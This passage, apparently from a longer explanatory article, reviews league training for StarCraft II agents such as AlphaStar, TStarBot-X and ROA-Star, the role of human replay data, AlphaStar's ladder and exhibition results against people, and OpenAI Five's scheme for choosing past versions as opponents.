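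Self-play alone came within 21 Elo points of the best method, but at a typical moment in training, the agent lost to at least one of its own earlier versions more often than not. A developer who looked only at Elo might have missed this forgetting and concluded that past versions were hardly worth keeping. Playing only past versions prevented most of the forgetting but slowed learning considerably. The mixture of self-play and PFSP kept the advantages of both.

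### Three million cycles

Vinyals and colleagues also counted rock-paper-scissors cycles among league members, including only those in which every win rate was at least 70%. About 3,000,000 of these cycles involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents.

Part of this difference arises because the league contained more exploiters. At one copy every 2 billion steps, the three main agents would have left about 285 copies, enough for roughly 3.8 million groups of three. A league of 900 has about 117 million other groups of three, each with at least one exploiter. About one in 40 of those groups formed a cycle, compared with one in 19,000 among main agents alone. Even after this rough correction, cycles were several hundred times rarer among the main agents.

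New main agents consistently beat older ones, so the league avoided the cycling that can occur in self-play. The equilibrium of the league's payoff table also supports this, because it put most of its weight on recent members. One member stayed in the equilibrium for five days before newer agents displaced it completely.

Still, all the main agents of a given race came from one continuously trained network, so they may have shared weaknesses that games among them could not reveal.

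### The 17 held-out strategies

DeepMind tested the main agents against 17 validation agents from outside the league. In AlphaStar, a policy can receive a description of a strategy as an extra input. The description lists the first 20 buildings and units to construct and summarizes what the player has by the end. AlphaStar's descriptions come from human games. The researchers picked 17 descriptions they found interesting and trained an agent to follow each one, using a league with no exploiters. The strategies included early flying units and the cannon rush, in which a player builds armed towers next to the opponent's base in the first minutes.

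According to the paper's text, the main agents did better against the validation agents as training went on. The caption of the corresponding graph defines the rising quantity as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, which would mean the main agents got worse. But the caption also presents the rise as evidence of robustness, so it very probably reverses the winners and losers.

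The validation agents were new to the main agents, but their strategies may not have been, because the main agents had started from a policy trained on human games and had also practised following descriptions drawn from such games. The validation agents did not learn from a league with exploiters, so they may have played their strategies less skilfully than a determined attacker would. The test shows that the main agents improved against a selection of human-style openings played by agents built in much the same way as themselves, but it gives little evidence of how they would do against strategies that nobody thought to include.

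AlphaStar could still struggle when a person used a strategy that its training had included. Huang, Wu and colleagues point out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that strong human players easily beat the finished AlphaStar with cannon rushes, although it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players.

### Why the exploiters stopped winning

The main exploiters did worse against the main agents as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues take this as another sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but it could equally mean that the exploiters had become too weak to find the remaining flaws. Each main exploiter was reset to the same supervised policy about once a day, so it had a day at most to catch up with main agents that might have been training for weeks.

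Later work supports the second explanation. Huang and colleagues built their own version of AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to counter either the main agent or the whole league. When the researchers gave them more direction, the exploiters kept finding weaknesses. Han and colleagues conclude from AlphaStar's results that the main exploiters' share of the computation would have been better used elsewhere.

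Computation was a serious constraint, because AlphaStar's twelve learners ran 192,000 games at once. Zhang and colleagues note that having three types of agent greatly increases the computation needed for training. Much of the later work on leagues is about getting useful exploiters with less of it.

### TStarBot-X: exploiters that keep what they have learned

Han and colleagues at Tencent first tried to copy AlphaStar's method at about one thirtieth of its training speed. Their league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters, and it played only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within a few days.

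The rules for restarting exploiters didn't work at this scale. Training them for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters took more than ten days per round, and training them for fewer left them too weak to challenge the main agent, which never restarted. They also restarted from a supervised policy weaker than AlphaStar's, which left them further behind each time.

TStarBot-X therefore let exploiters build on earlier ones. A new exploiter could continue from a past exploiter that won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, preferably the one closest to 50%. An exploiter in that range could still beat the main agent but had room to improve. If there was none, the new exploiter started from a supervised policy. Some of these policies had extra training on human games that featured a particular unit or tactic, so that exploiters would begin with different strategies.

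Han and colleagues made two further changes to the main agent's training. They wrote a few rules of play into the agent, such as preparing air defences after seeing enemy aircraft. In the last 15 days of the 57-day run, they also kept the agent's opening play close to that of its version from about 12 hours earlier.

In week-long comparisons, the new exploiters barely improved the league's overall performance, but they made the main agents clearly stronger than those from the copy of AlphaStar's league. Overall strength can evidently be a poor measure of how well a league trains its main agent. The hand-written rules helped slightly, and keeping the policy close to its recent version helped a lot.

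The finished agent won 35 of 36 games against four people ranked in StarCraft's top two leagues, Master and Grandmaster. Both Master players specialised in other races and had to play Zerg, and none of the four played more than 13 games. Unlike its opponents, the agent could see the whole map without moving a camera. The one player who beat it said it was poor at multitasking.

Han and colleagues also found that AlphaStar's Zerg agent used only four types of fighting unit in every match they examined against a human Zerg player. A varied league therefore doesn't necessarily produce a varied main agent. A single strategy can still be hard to beat, but opponents who met it again would know what to expect.

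### Minimax Exploiter: using the victim's own estimates

Most exploiters learn only from the final result, so they may play thousands of moves without finding out which ones helped. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give them earlier feedback by consulting the main agent's own estimate of its prospects. After each action the exploiter receives

R − αγ · max Q(s′, a),

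where R is the ordinary reward and s′ is the new situation. Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of how well it will do if it takes action a, and the maximum is over all its actions. The discount factor γ is close to 1, and the small number α controls how much the estimate counts. An exploiter therefore loses a little reward whenever the main agent thinks it is doing well. The extra term disappears when the game ends.

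The researchers shift the extra term so that it is never positive, because otherwise an exploiter might prolong a favourable game to keep collecting reward instead of winning. They also keep α low because the main agent's estimates can be wrong. In Connect Four, a learner that relied entirely on a flawed opponent's evaluation failed to learn, while one that gave it a weight of 0.01 learned faster than normal.

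Researchers, several of whom work at Ubisoft, tested a full league in the company's sword-fighting video game For Honor, without league exploiters or human data. In three 24-hour runs, each league with the new reward produced 11 exploiters that could beat the main agent in 85% of duels, more than any league with another reward. The difference was smaller in a 100-hour test, where the new reward produced 16 successful exploiters and the ordinary reward produced 13.

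The resulting main agent won 80% of 1,000 duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. It also won 70% against the agent whose exploiters received extra reward for avoiding hits, and 66% against the one whose exploiters received extra reward for landing them. These comparisons used the best of three runs for each method, and the agents didn't play people or opponents from outside the four leagues.

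The method may also miss some of the worst weaknesses, those that occur where an agent is confident and wrong, as with the Go program from earlier that passed because it expected to win. There, the extra term would penalize an exploiter for steering towards the positions that beat the agent. A low α limits the problem, since the final result still counts for much more, but the early feedback still discourages those positions.

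### ROA-Star: telling exploiters where to look

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, called their 2023 system ROA-Star. They kept AlphaStar's arrangement of one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters for a single race, Protoss. They gave most of the exploiters a strategy to follow, taken from 193 descriptions drawn from human games.

At each restart, an exploiter had a 30% chance of starting from the current main agent and practising one of the strategies with which that agent won most often. This could expose mistakes in how the main agent carried out or answered its own best plans. The exploiter had a 50% chance of starting from the supervised policy and practising a strategy that the main agent had trouble following. It got a reward for each correct step in the build order up to the first mistake, so it couldn't score well by skipping a difficult but essential building.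 The other 20% of the time, it was free to choose its own strategy, as in AlphaStar.

ROA-Star's agents also learned to infer what the opponent was doing out of sight. The researchers trained a separate network on human games to predict the opponent's hidden buildings, units and research, and gave its output to the agents. Every 30 seconds, an agent earned a reward if new information had made this prediction more accurate, which encouraged it to send scouts.

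Huang and colleagues compared ten days of this training with ten days of their own version of AlphaStar's league. Each final main agent then played every member of both leagues:

| | AlphaStar's method | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The averages differ by only 14 points, but the agent trained with AlphaStar's method had at least one opponent it almost never beat. But the comparison applies to a small copy of AlphaStar, in which each learner processed about 9.5 billion steps in ten days, around a twentieth as many as DeepMind's main agents.

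In the full 50-day run, ROA-Star's main agent trained for about a quarter as many steps as AlphaStar's. Huang and colleagues tested it on three leading professionals, who each played it 20 times. The players could watch recordings between games and look for weaknesses, and two of them chose to be paid more for winning than for losing. This was a much harder test than a few games against people who had never seen the agent. ROA-Star beat one player 12–8 and tied the other two 10–10. Against herO, then the world's second-ranked Protoss player, it won one best-of-three match 2–0 and lost another 1–2.

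The researchers conclude that the professionals never found a strategy that could beat the agent consistently. But they report that the agent led all three players early on and that its win rate fell as the players learned more about it. It must therefore have lost more than half of the later games in the two series that ended 10–10. Twenty games are too few to show whether the decline would have continued.

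## AlphaStar: what the human replays supplied

Every learner in AlphaStar's league began as a copy of a network trained to imitate human players, and human games influenced the main agents throughout training. DeepMind's tests of exploiters and past versions all kept this human data, so they don't show how much it contributed. A separate set of small experiments removed the data piece by piece.

### Learning to imitate

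Vinyals and colleagues started with 971,000 recorded games by players with a matchmaking rating (MMR, the ladder's version of Elo) above 3500, roughly the top 22%. For each race, they trained a network to predict the player's next action. The network's error was −ln q, where q was the probability it gave to the action the player took. A probability of 50% gave an error of 0.69, and a probability of 1% gave an error of 4.6. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the average error.

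The network also received a statistic, z, that described the player's strategy in the game it was imitating. z combines the player's build order with a record of which units, buildings and upgrades appeared at any point in the game. The researchers blanked out z in 10% of cases so that the network also learned to play without being given a plan, as the main agents later did on the public ladder.

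The researchers then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6200. This raised its win rate against Elite, one of the game's built-in bots, from 87% to 96% in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

Before these imitation agents had played any practice games of their own, DeepMind entered them on the ladder for 30 games per race. Their ratings were 3,947 for Terran, 3,607 for Protoss and 3,544 for Zerg. The average, 3,699, is above 84% of ranked players.

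That is a surprisingly good result for pure imitation. Irpan (2019), in *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, explains why he had expected imitation to fail in such a long game. When an imitator makes a mistake, it reaches a situation its human examples rarely cover, so it is more likely to make another. In the worst case, the number of errors grows with the square of the game's length. For example, if an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping at each move and plays badly after its first slip, it would make on average about 19 bad moves in a game of 200 moves, but about 370 in a game of 1,000.

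Irpan, who had worked on robot learning, suspects that the size and variety of the replay collection helped. Games by players of many levels contain plenty of mistakes and examples of how people recover from them. Compounding errors could also help explain why the agents were rated about 2,500 points below the players whose wins they were last trained on.

### Human play inside the league

Reinforcement learning could have trained these human habits away, so DeepMind repeatedly reintroduced them. Exploiters returned to the imitation policy whenever they reset, so their new attacks developed from human-like play.

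There was also a standing penalty. Throughout reinforcement learning, an agent lost reward whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

where p and q are the probabilities that two policies give to each action a. It is zero only when the two policies agree. An agent could still abandon a human habit, but only if doing so won enough games to outweigh the penalty.

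In some games, main agents also earned rewards for staying close to a human plan, a z drawn at random from the human records. For the build order, the system measured closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into another. If the plan was pylon, gateway, assimilator, cybernetics core and the agent left out the assimilator, the distance was 1. For the rest of z, the system counted the items that appeared in only the plan or only the game. Each kind of reward applied with a probability of 25%. In other games, the agent had no assigned plan and chose its own strategy.

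The replays affected how AlphaStar controlled its units as well as its strategy. AlphaStar could select groups of units more flexibly than a person can, but it didn't seem to exploit this, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to its initial training on human play. DeepMind's earlier post, *AlphaStar* (January 2019), gives imitation as one reason the first version took fewer actions per minute than the professionals it played.

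### Why trial and error rarely finds aircraft

To win with aircraft, an agent has to gather the right resources, construct several buildings in the right order, produce the aircraft and control them well. This takes thousands of steps, and the agent receives the result only at the end of the game. Vinyals and colleagues think undirected exploration is highly unlikely to complete the whole sequence.

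As a simplified example, suppose a plan needs 20 particular choices in a row, each from ten options. A learner that chooses at random would complete it once in 10^20 games. If the learner has copied people well enough to make the right choice 80% of the time, it would complete the plan about once in 90 games, often enough to start learning whether the plan works.

Early results with the game fit this account. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game as a research environment, reported that standard reinforcement learning agents could not beat even the easiest built-in bot in the full game.

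An agent can also lose a strategy it has found. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post that accompanied the main paper, describes this as a vicious circle. Some strategies are easier to improve, so the agent practises them more. The others then look worse by comparison, and the agent eventually drops them. Starting from human play gives the agent a range of strategies, and the penalty and the rewards for following z keep it practising them.

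Exploiters also learn by trial and error, so they can't be relied on to discover the missing strategies. DeepMind judged that even with a full league, a system without prior knowledge would have "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies, but it did not report running a full league without such knowledge.

### What happened without the human data

DeepMind did test smaller versions. Vinyals and colleagues report these ratings:

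| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for departing from that policy | 1400 |
| The same, with the strategy statistic z as well | 1540 |

A bot that never acts defines zero on this scale. The game's Elite bot rated 603 and its "very easy" bot rated 418, so the agent trained without human data rated below the very easy bot.

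The setting was the same as in the small league tests: one map, Protoss against Protoss, only main agents, and 10 billion steps of reinforcement learning.

When the agent started from human play but trained without the penalty, it was only 84 points better after 10 billion steps than the imitation policy it began with, enough to win about 58% of games between them on the paper's scale. Adding the penalty raised the agent another 380 points, enough to win about 83% of games against the version without it. Most of reinforcement learning's gain over imitation therefore depended on keeping human play as a reference during training.

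This makes it harder to treat human data as just a head start. Czarnecki and colleagues suggested that imitation places an agent higher up the spinning top, where a smaller population is enough for further progress. If imitation did nothing more, the agent that only started from human data should have improved about as fast as the one that also had the penalty.

But the penalty for departing from the human reference policy may have helped partly by keeping learning stable, which a penalty tied to another policy might also have done. Han and colleagues greatly improved TStarBot-X by holding the agent close to its own recent version, which added no new human strategies. DeepMind could have tested this explanation by comparing the human reference with an equally strong pull towards an earlier version of the agent, but its paper reports no such run.

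DeepMind added z only after the penalty, so the 140 points measure what z contributed with the penalty already in place. Without the penalty, z might have contributed much more, because both keep human strategies in use. No run applied the penalty to an agent that started from random weights.

The rating of 149 shows that learning without human data failed within a fixed training budget, about a twentieth of the full run. DeepMind's researchers said in early 2019 that an early version had beaten the built-in bots using basic strategies learned entirely from self-play. Agents without human data can therefore do better than the very easy bot, though beating the built-in bots is far from playing at a professional level.

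The choice of test opponents may have exaggerated the gap, because all 57 had learned from human play in some way and so suited agents with the same background. But this can't explain much of a 1,391-point difference when the weaker agent rates below a beginner's bot.

### Where the league's diversity came from

The human replays may have supplied most of the strategies, with league training preserving the good ones, improving their execution and discarding the rest. Alternatively, the replays may have gotten the agents past the exploration problem, after which the agents developed their own strategies and counters through league training.

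The imitation agents could already build every unit in the game, and their play varied noticeably from one game to the next. League training then repeatedly reset exploiters to the imitation policy and rewarded main agents for following human plans. This supports the first reading, since much of the variety existed before the league began and DeepMind designed the training to preserve it.

The best evidence for the second reading is how strategies changed during training. In the January version of AlphaStar, which played only Protoss against Protoss, agents in the league at first favoured risky early attacks such as cannon rushes. According to DeepMind, they later dropped these for other strategies, including building more workers than a base normally has and sacrificing two flying units to disrupt the opponent's economy. Dropping the rushes could be simple selection among human strategies,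 but the later strategies look more like discoveries.

Professional players disagreed about how human AlphaStar's play looked. Dario "TLO" Wünsch said the January version turned well-known strategies on their heads and showed him some he hadn't thought of. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who lost to it 5–0, was struck by its "very human style of gameplay". Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer said the final version's strategies and style were entirely its own. DeepMind chose these comments for its announcements, and Wünsch is one of the paper's authors. Even if the comments are accurate, an unusual style could come from combining human openings with unusual timing and control.

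The rating experiments don't settle the matter, because DeepMind varied the human data and the exploiters separately:

| | No exploiters | Main and league exploiters |
|---|---|---|
| No human data | 149 | Not tested |
| All uses of human data | 1540 | 1824 |

The missing run would show whether exploiters can find useful strategies without human play. The exploiters in the bottom row added 284 points, perhaps by discovering new attacks. But they kept restarting from the imitation policy, so they may also have reintroduced human tricks that the main agents had neglected.

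Deleting the human data from AlphaStar's league wouldn't be a fair test either, because at every reset a main exploiter would return to random play and face main agents with weeks of training. A league without human data would need some other way to start its exploiters. Bairamian and colleagues successfully ran a league without human data in For Honor, but learning to win a sword duel requires much less exploration than learning to run an economy and an army.

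TStarBot-X offers some indirect evidence for the second reading. Its main agents grew stronger when exploiters could build on earlier ones, so it was useful to keep what exploiters had learned in the league, at least at that smaller scale and with a weaker imitation policy.

The imitation policy could build every unit, but the finished Zerg agent relied on very few. The human strategies may therefore have mattered mostly as practice opponents, which a main agent had to learn to beat but not necessarily use.

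The ablation gives good reason to think that human play did more than get the agents started, but it doesn't show that the league's best strategies came from human play. To find that out, researchers would need to trace individual strategies through training and check which already appeared in the replays.

### StarCraft II after AlphaStar

Several later systems that challenged strong players, including TStarBot-X, ROA-Star and Commander, used less computation than AlphaStar but still learned from replays. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes Commander, which beat two Grandmaster players in a live event. It used far fewer human games than AlphaStar and about a tenth of the computation or less. To make up for the smaller set of games, its developers carefully adjusted the imitation stage and put more main agents in the league to increase diversity. Commander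 also used strategy statistics from human games during reinforcement learning, and Yin and colleagues report that these helped a lot in both Commander's and AlphaStar's ablations.

Commander shows that a strong agent needs fewer than AlphaStar's 971,000 replays, but not how few would be enough, because its developers also changed the training method.

The same survey describes systems for other large strategy games that were trained without an imitation stage. JueWu, which plays the team game Honor of Kings, used human records only to choose balanced teams of characters for its first stage of training. OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, used no human games but trained for more than ten months. Long games with many possible actions therefore don't always require imitation, though training without it can take a long time.

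*Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based agents* (2021) combined imitation and reinforcement learning on limited hardware and without a league. All three of its reinforcement learning runs improved significantly on the imitation agents they started from. One agent trained only against an easy built-in bot and found a strategy that also worked moderately well against a hard one. These agents could compete only with some of the built-in bots, so the results are weak evidence about play at AlphaStar's level.

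*Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) trained its agent only against itself and several scripted opponents. The agent did not play the built-in bots until it was tested. The researchers had divided the game into modules by hand, which gave the agent some of the structure that AlphaStar had to learn from replays.

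## AlphaStar against people: ladder ratings and the weaknesses players found

The ratings in AlphaStar's ablations come from games between programs. DeepMind also tested the agents against people, in private matches with two professionals in December 2018, on the public ladder in the summer of 2019, and at a fan convention that November. These players had very different chances to learn how AlphaStar played, which affects how much we can conclude from the scores.

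### Ten wins and one loss

Dario "TLO" Wünsch lost 0–5 to AlphaStar on 12 December, and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz lost by the same score a week later. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO normally plays Zerg. Synced (2019) reports that TLO practised about a hundred games as Protoss beforehand and judged himself "not pro level" with it.

These early agents had fewer restrictions than the ones that later played on the ladder. They could act more often, and they saw everything within sight of their units at once, whereas a person has to move a camera to see different parts of the map.

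DeepMind kept the results secret until a livestream on 24 January 2019, when MaNa played one more game, against a prototype that had to use a camera. MaNa won, which *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) attributes to a blatant failure in how the agent managed its units. MaNa harassed AlphaStar with a warp prism, a flying transport that can drop soldiers and pick them up again before the defenders arrive. According to a commenter on the article's LessWrong copy, AlphaStar chased the transport with three oracles, aircraft that can't shoot at other aircraft. A single phoenix, which can, would have been enough to destroy the transport, but the agent didn't build one.

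In December, DeepMind had entered a different agent in every game, so the ten wins were good evidence about its collection of agents but showed little about how a single agent would hold up in a longer series. The Escapist notes that the players often spotted a weakness, lost anyway, and never met that agent again. For example, a developer could have three rock-paper-scissors agents, one that always throws rock, one that always throws paper and one that always throws scissors, and pick one at random for every round. No opponent could expect to do better than break even against the three together, but anyone who had seen one agent's throw would beat it in every round of a rematch.

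MaNa's sixth opponent was also new to him, so a rematch can't be the whole explanation for his win. Korzekwa considers three other explanations. One is that the agent may have struggled with the camera, because it seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map and less willing to split its army. Another is that it had only half as much training as the agents that had beaten MaNa. In DeepMind's league, agents with that little training lost to the better-trained ones 94% of the time.

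The third possibility is that all the agents had obvious flaws and that MaNa had worked out how to exploit them by his sixth game. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the shorter training mattered most, but he finds this explanation hard to dismiss. An agent learns to counter only the tactics its training opponents use. If the December agents never trained against harassment like MaNa's, they too may have been unable to counter it.

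### Strategy or precise control

Many viewers thought AlphaStar had won the ten games because it controlled its units faster and more accurately than a person can. In its January 2019 announcement, DeepMind credited the wins to better strategic decisions, not to click rate or the interface. In *AI Hasn't Really Mastered StarCraft II*, Young admired the system but objected that DeepMind had made AlphaStar's limits on speed and perception sound human when they weren't.

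AlphaStar was slower than MaNa in their second game as measured by actions per minute, the usual metric. It averaged 180 to his 270, and its fastest five seconds ran at a rate of 495 to his 615. Korzekwa reviewed the replay and found that MaNa was fastest early on, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, where most of its actions were precisely timed orders to fighting units.

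Korzekwa then measured bursts of activity in 15 games between professionals. The players typically peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and he found nobody who clearly exceeded 450. Serral, one of the world's top players, sustained 600 for ten seconds, but about a third of those actions came from holding down a key. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 or more in combat in each of its five wins over MaNa. Korzekwa sorted the actions by eye and isn't an expert player, but the gap is large, and he concludes that speed substantially influenced the match.

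Good control can also make up for bad decisions. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on the fan site Team Liquid, describes agents that damaged their own units and attacked defences on high ground but still overpowered their opponents.

In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) argue that no comparison between a person and a program can be completely fair. They also cite a different defence of the early AlphaStar, which is that its developers want methods that work on real-world problems, so an agent that fully uses its advantages is doing what they hoped for. This is reasonable as engineering, but it doesn't help us judge whether the league prepared AlphaStar for human strategies.

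For the ladder test, DeepMind worked out tighter limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to process an observation and act, and on average it observed the game only every 370 milliseconds. It averaged between 200 and 259 actions per minute, depending on its race, compared with 234 to 317 for human players, and its peaks were also lower.

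TLO, one of the paper's authors, advised DeepMind on these limits. He found AlphaStar's control excellent and precise, but not beyond what a person could theoretically achieve. He also noticed that it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places. AlphaStar still had some advantages over people. It sent its orders straight to the game, so it couldn't press the wrong key, and it received details such as the armour upgrades of enemy units, which people have to infer or remember.

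When Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind raised the limit on actions in a small-scale test, the trained agent got weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting unit control instead of learning varied strategies. Lowering the limit substantially also made it weaker. Speed probably decided some of the games against MaNa, but it is a much less convincing explanation for the ladder results.

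### The ladder test

In July 2019, players on the European servers of Battle.net, StarCraft II's official ladder, received a notice that they could opt in to games against AlphaStar. Most did. DeepMind entered three versions under anonymous account names:

| Version | League training | Games per race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | None (imitation only) | 30 | Above 84% of ranked players |
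| Middle | 27 days | 60 | Top 0.5% |
| Final | 44 days | 30 | 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran, 5,835 as Zerg; above 99.8% |

AlphaStar used one agent for each race, so a changing line-up no longer protected it. The matchmaking system chose its opponents and maps. Blizzard had updated the maps a few weeks earlier, and only four of the seven were old ones. DeepMind limited AlphaStar to those four instead of retraining it. Human players may also exclude maps, as long as they keep at least four.

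AlphaStar therefore faced new opponents on familiar maps. David Churchill, who runs an annual StarCraft AI tournament and reviewed the paper, points out in Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Mastered Backgammon, Chess and Go. Now It Takes On StarCraft II* that AlphaStar has to train on any new map, while people adapt much more quickly.

DeepMind wanted the games to be blind, but some players worked out which accounts were AlphaStar's. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. The replays also contained actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. Players identified the accounts after 50 games of the middle test, and DeepMind halted that test while AlphaStar's rating was still rising. It spread the final version's games over several accounts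 to make AlphaStar harder to recognise. That version won 61 of its 90 games.

The new accounts started from ratings drawn at random from around the middle version's level, so Vinyals and colleagues didn't rely on the ratings that Battle.net displayed. They looked for the rating r that best explained the results, using Blizzard's own model. In that model, the chance of beating an opponent rated s is about

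Φ((r − s) / 568),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. As a check, they applied the method to TLO's 200 most recent games and got 6,334. His average on Battle.net was 6,336.

The same model gives a rough estimate of how much luck could have affected a rating based on 30 games. Against evenly matched opponents, the number of wins has a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½), or 2.7 games, which is about 9 percentage points of win rate. Near an even match, each rating point changes the expected win rate by 0.399/568, or 0.07 percentage points. The rating's standard error is therefore about 130 points, and a 95% interval extends roughly 260 points either way.

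AlphaStar's true rating could plausibly be from about 6,000 to 6,550 as Protoss and from about 5,600 to 6,100 as Zerg. The 440-point gap between them is probably real, because the standard error of the difference is about 180. The Terran rating is close enough to each of the others that chance could explain either difference.

AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 European players active enough to have a rank. That leaves around 180 who were better, a group that includes many professionals. According to Blizzard's model, AlphaStar would win about 46% of its games as Protoss against a player with TLO's rating, but only 19% as Zerg. Churchill similarly said AlphaStar had beaten low-tier professionals, whom he compared to NBA benchwarmers.

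The rating model fitted AlphaStar's results about as well as it fitted those of strong human players. The results showed no sign that AlphaStar did unusually badly against particular kinds of opponent, but a weakness that few people know how to exploit could easily go unnoticed in 90 games.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does "not directly measure AlphaStar's susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". They aimed to measure its strength under roughly stable conditions. In their calculation, they treated the games as independent results from a player of constant strength, which would be wrong if opponents were learning to beat it.

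Anonymity made such learning difficult. A player who noticed an odd mistake had no particular reason to think the opponent was a program that would repeat it, and no easy way to find that opponent again. The precautions that made the rating more trustworthy also protected AlphaStar from the people most likely to beat it. The professionals who studied ROA-Star didn't face this obstacle, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it.

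### BlizzCon

At BlizzCon, Blizzard's convention in California on 1 and 2 November 2019, visitors could play AlphaStar on public machines, knowing what they were facing. *BlizzCon 2019 attendees tried to beat Google’s DeepMind A.I. in StarCraft II* (Mamiit, 2019) describes the same camera and action limits as on the ladder but gives no scores. According to *Take That, Humans!*, visitors stood in line to play and generally lost badly.

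The games with Serral would be the most informative, but the evidence about them is poor. Scientific American reported just before the convention that AlphaStar could not beat the world's best player. In a Team Liquid forum thread to which franzji (2019) contributed, one poster writes that AlphaStar then beat Serral 4–1 in Zerg against Zerg games, and links to messages by TLO. Another adds that Serral could not use his own equipment or set up his keyboard shortcuts, a serious handicap for someone who gives several orders a second. A third believes that one side played Protoss, not Zerg.

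Earlier in the same thread, *AlphaStar reaches GM in all three races* (2019), a poster claims that Serral had already beaten AlphaStar when it played Terran. Without official records, these claims are only leads. Even if the 4–1 score is correct, five games on unfamiliar equipment are weak evidence. A player as good as AlphaStar would lose at least four of five games about 19% of the time.

### What the replays show

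DeepMind published the replays of all AlphaStar's online games with the paper. Players had been sharing replays of suspected AlphaStar games since the summer, and Korzekwa looked at some of these before the paper appeared. He describes an opponent that trapped itself in its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to reach one cleverly placed enemy unit, and kept using a strategy after it had stopped working. He considers these mistakes similar to the one MaNa exploited.

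The accounts in these replays were only suspected to be AlphaStar's. One good clue was that they never used control groups, the saved selections that let a player pick out part of an army with one key. Korzekwa knows of no strong human player who does without them. Lowko, a Dutch streamer, watched the replay of a game he had won and found that his opponent hadn't used them either. Near the end, the opponent had also lifted its buildings off the ground and flown workers into his base to fight. The game was already lost by then, so this strange behavior isn't evidence of a weakness that opponents could use.

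Raza "RazerBlader" Sekha, a British professional, described a game that AlphaStar lost to an unusual army made up entirely of aircraft. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, another British professional, said that it often failed to make the most efficient strategic decisions. Churchill told Scientific American that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before, but strong players also beat it with cannon rushes, which its training had included.

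Forum posters went much further. In the same thread, a poster named franzji claims that AlphaStar will walk into the same trap again and again, and points to the longest Terran–Zerg game in the published replays. He compares its decisions to those of a Platinum player, a rank well below Grandmaster, and guarantees he could crush it. The commenter on LessWrong complains that the ladder agents rarely scouted and didn't switch to different units during a game.

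These are opinions about selected games, and people are more likely to share a game in which a program looks foolish. A Platinum player would not win 61 of 90 games at that level. The claim about traps is more plausible. AlphaStar's weights were fixed, so it couldn't learn from one game to the next. It had memory within each game, but would have learned to use it against repeated traps only if its league opponents had set them.

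## Dota 2 and Capture the Flag: agents that people could play again and again

Most of AlphaStar's ladder opponents didn't know they were playing a program and had no easy way to play against it again. By contrast, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five, its agent for the team game Dota 2, as often as they liked for four days in April 2019. DeepMind had already asked two professional games testers to spend hours looking for weaknesses in its agents for Capture the Flag. Neither company trained these agents to imitate human games.

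### How OpenAI Five chose its opponents

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls a hero, which has its own abilities and grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and a team sees only what is near its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which five copies of one network controlled a team's five heroes.

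OpenAI Five had no league and no exploiters. It played 80% of its training games against its current policy and 20% against its own past versions, so that it wouldn't forget how to handle a wide variety of opponents. Each past version i had a quality score q(i), and the probability of choosing it was

p(i) = exp(q(i)) / Σ exp(q(j)),

where the sum runs over all the past versions. A new version entered the pool with the highest score already there. Whenever the agent beat version i, that version's score fell by

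0.01 / (N · p(i)),

where N is the number of past versions. If the agent lost, the score stayed the same.

Dividing by p(i) corrects for how often each version is selected. In a pool of 100, a version with a 1% chance of being selected loses 0.01 points per defeat, and one with a 0.1% chance loses 0.1 points. Over many games, a version's score therefore falls in proportion to the agent's win rate against it. If the agent always beats version A and beats version B half the time, A's score will have fallen about one point further than B's after 20,000 games against the pool. The agent will then play B about 2.7 times as often as A.

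Like PFSP, this system gives more games to opponents that can still beat the agent. But an opponent's score never rises, so if the agent forgets how to beat an old version, that version is chosen more often only as the other scores fall.

### Preparing for unusual play

OpenAI had reason to worry about opponents who played strangely. Its earlier one-on-one bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, one of the world's top players, in August 2017, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Yet OpenAI (2019) wrote that it had known this bot "would be exploitable through clever strategies".

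For the five-player agent, the developers tried to make training games varied enough to cover the situations that people might create. They randomized several things:

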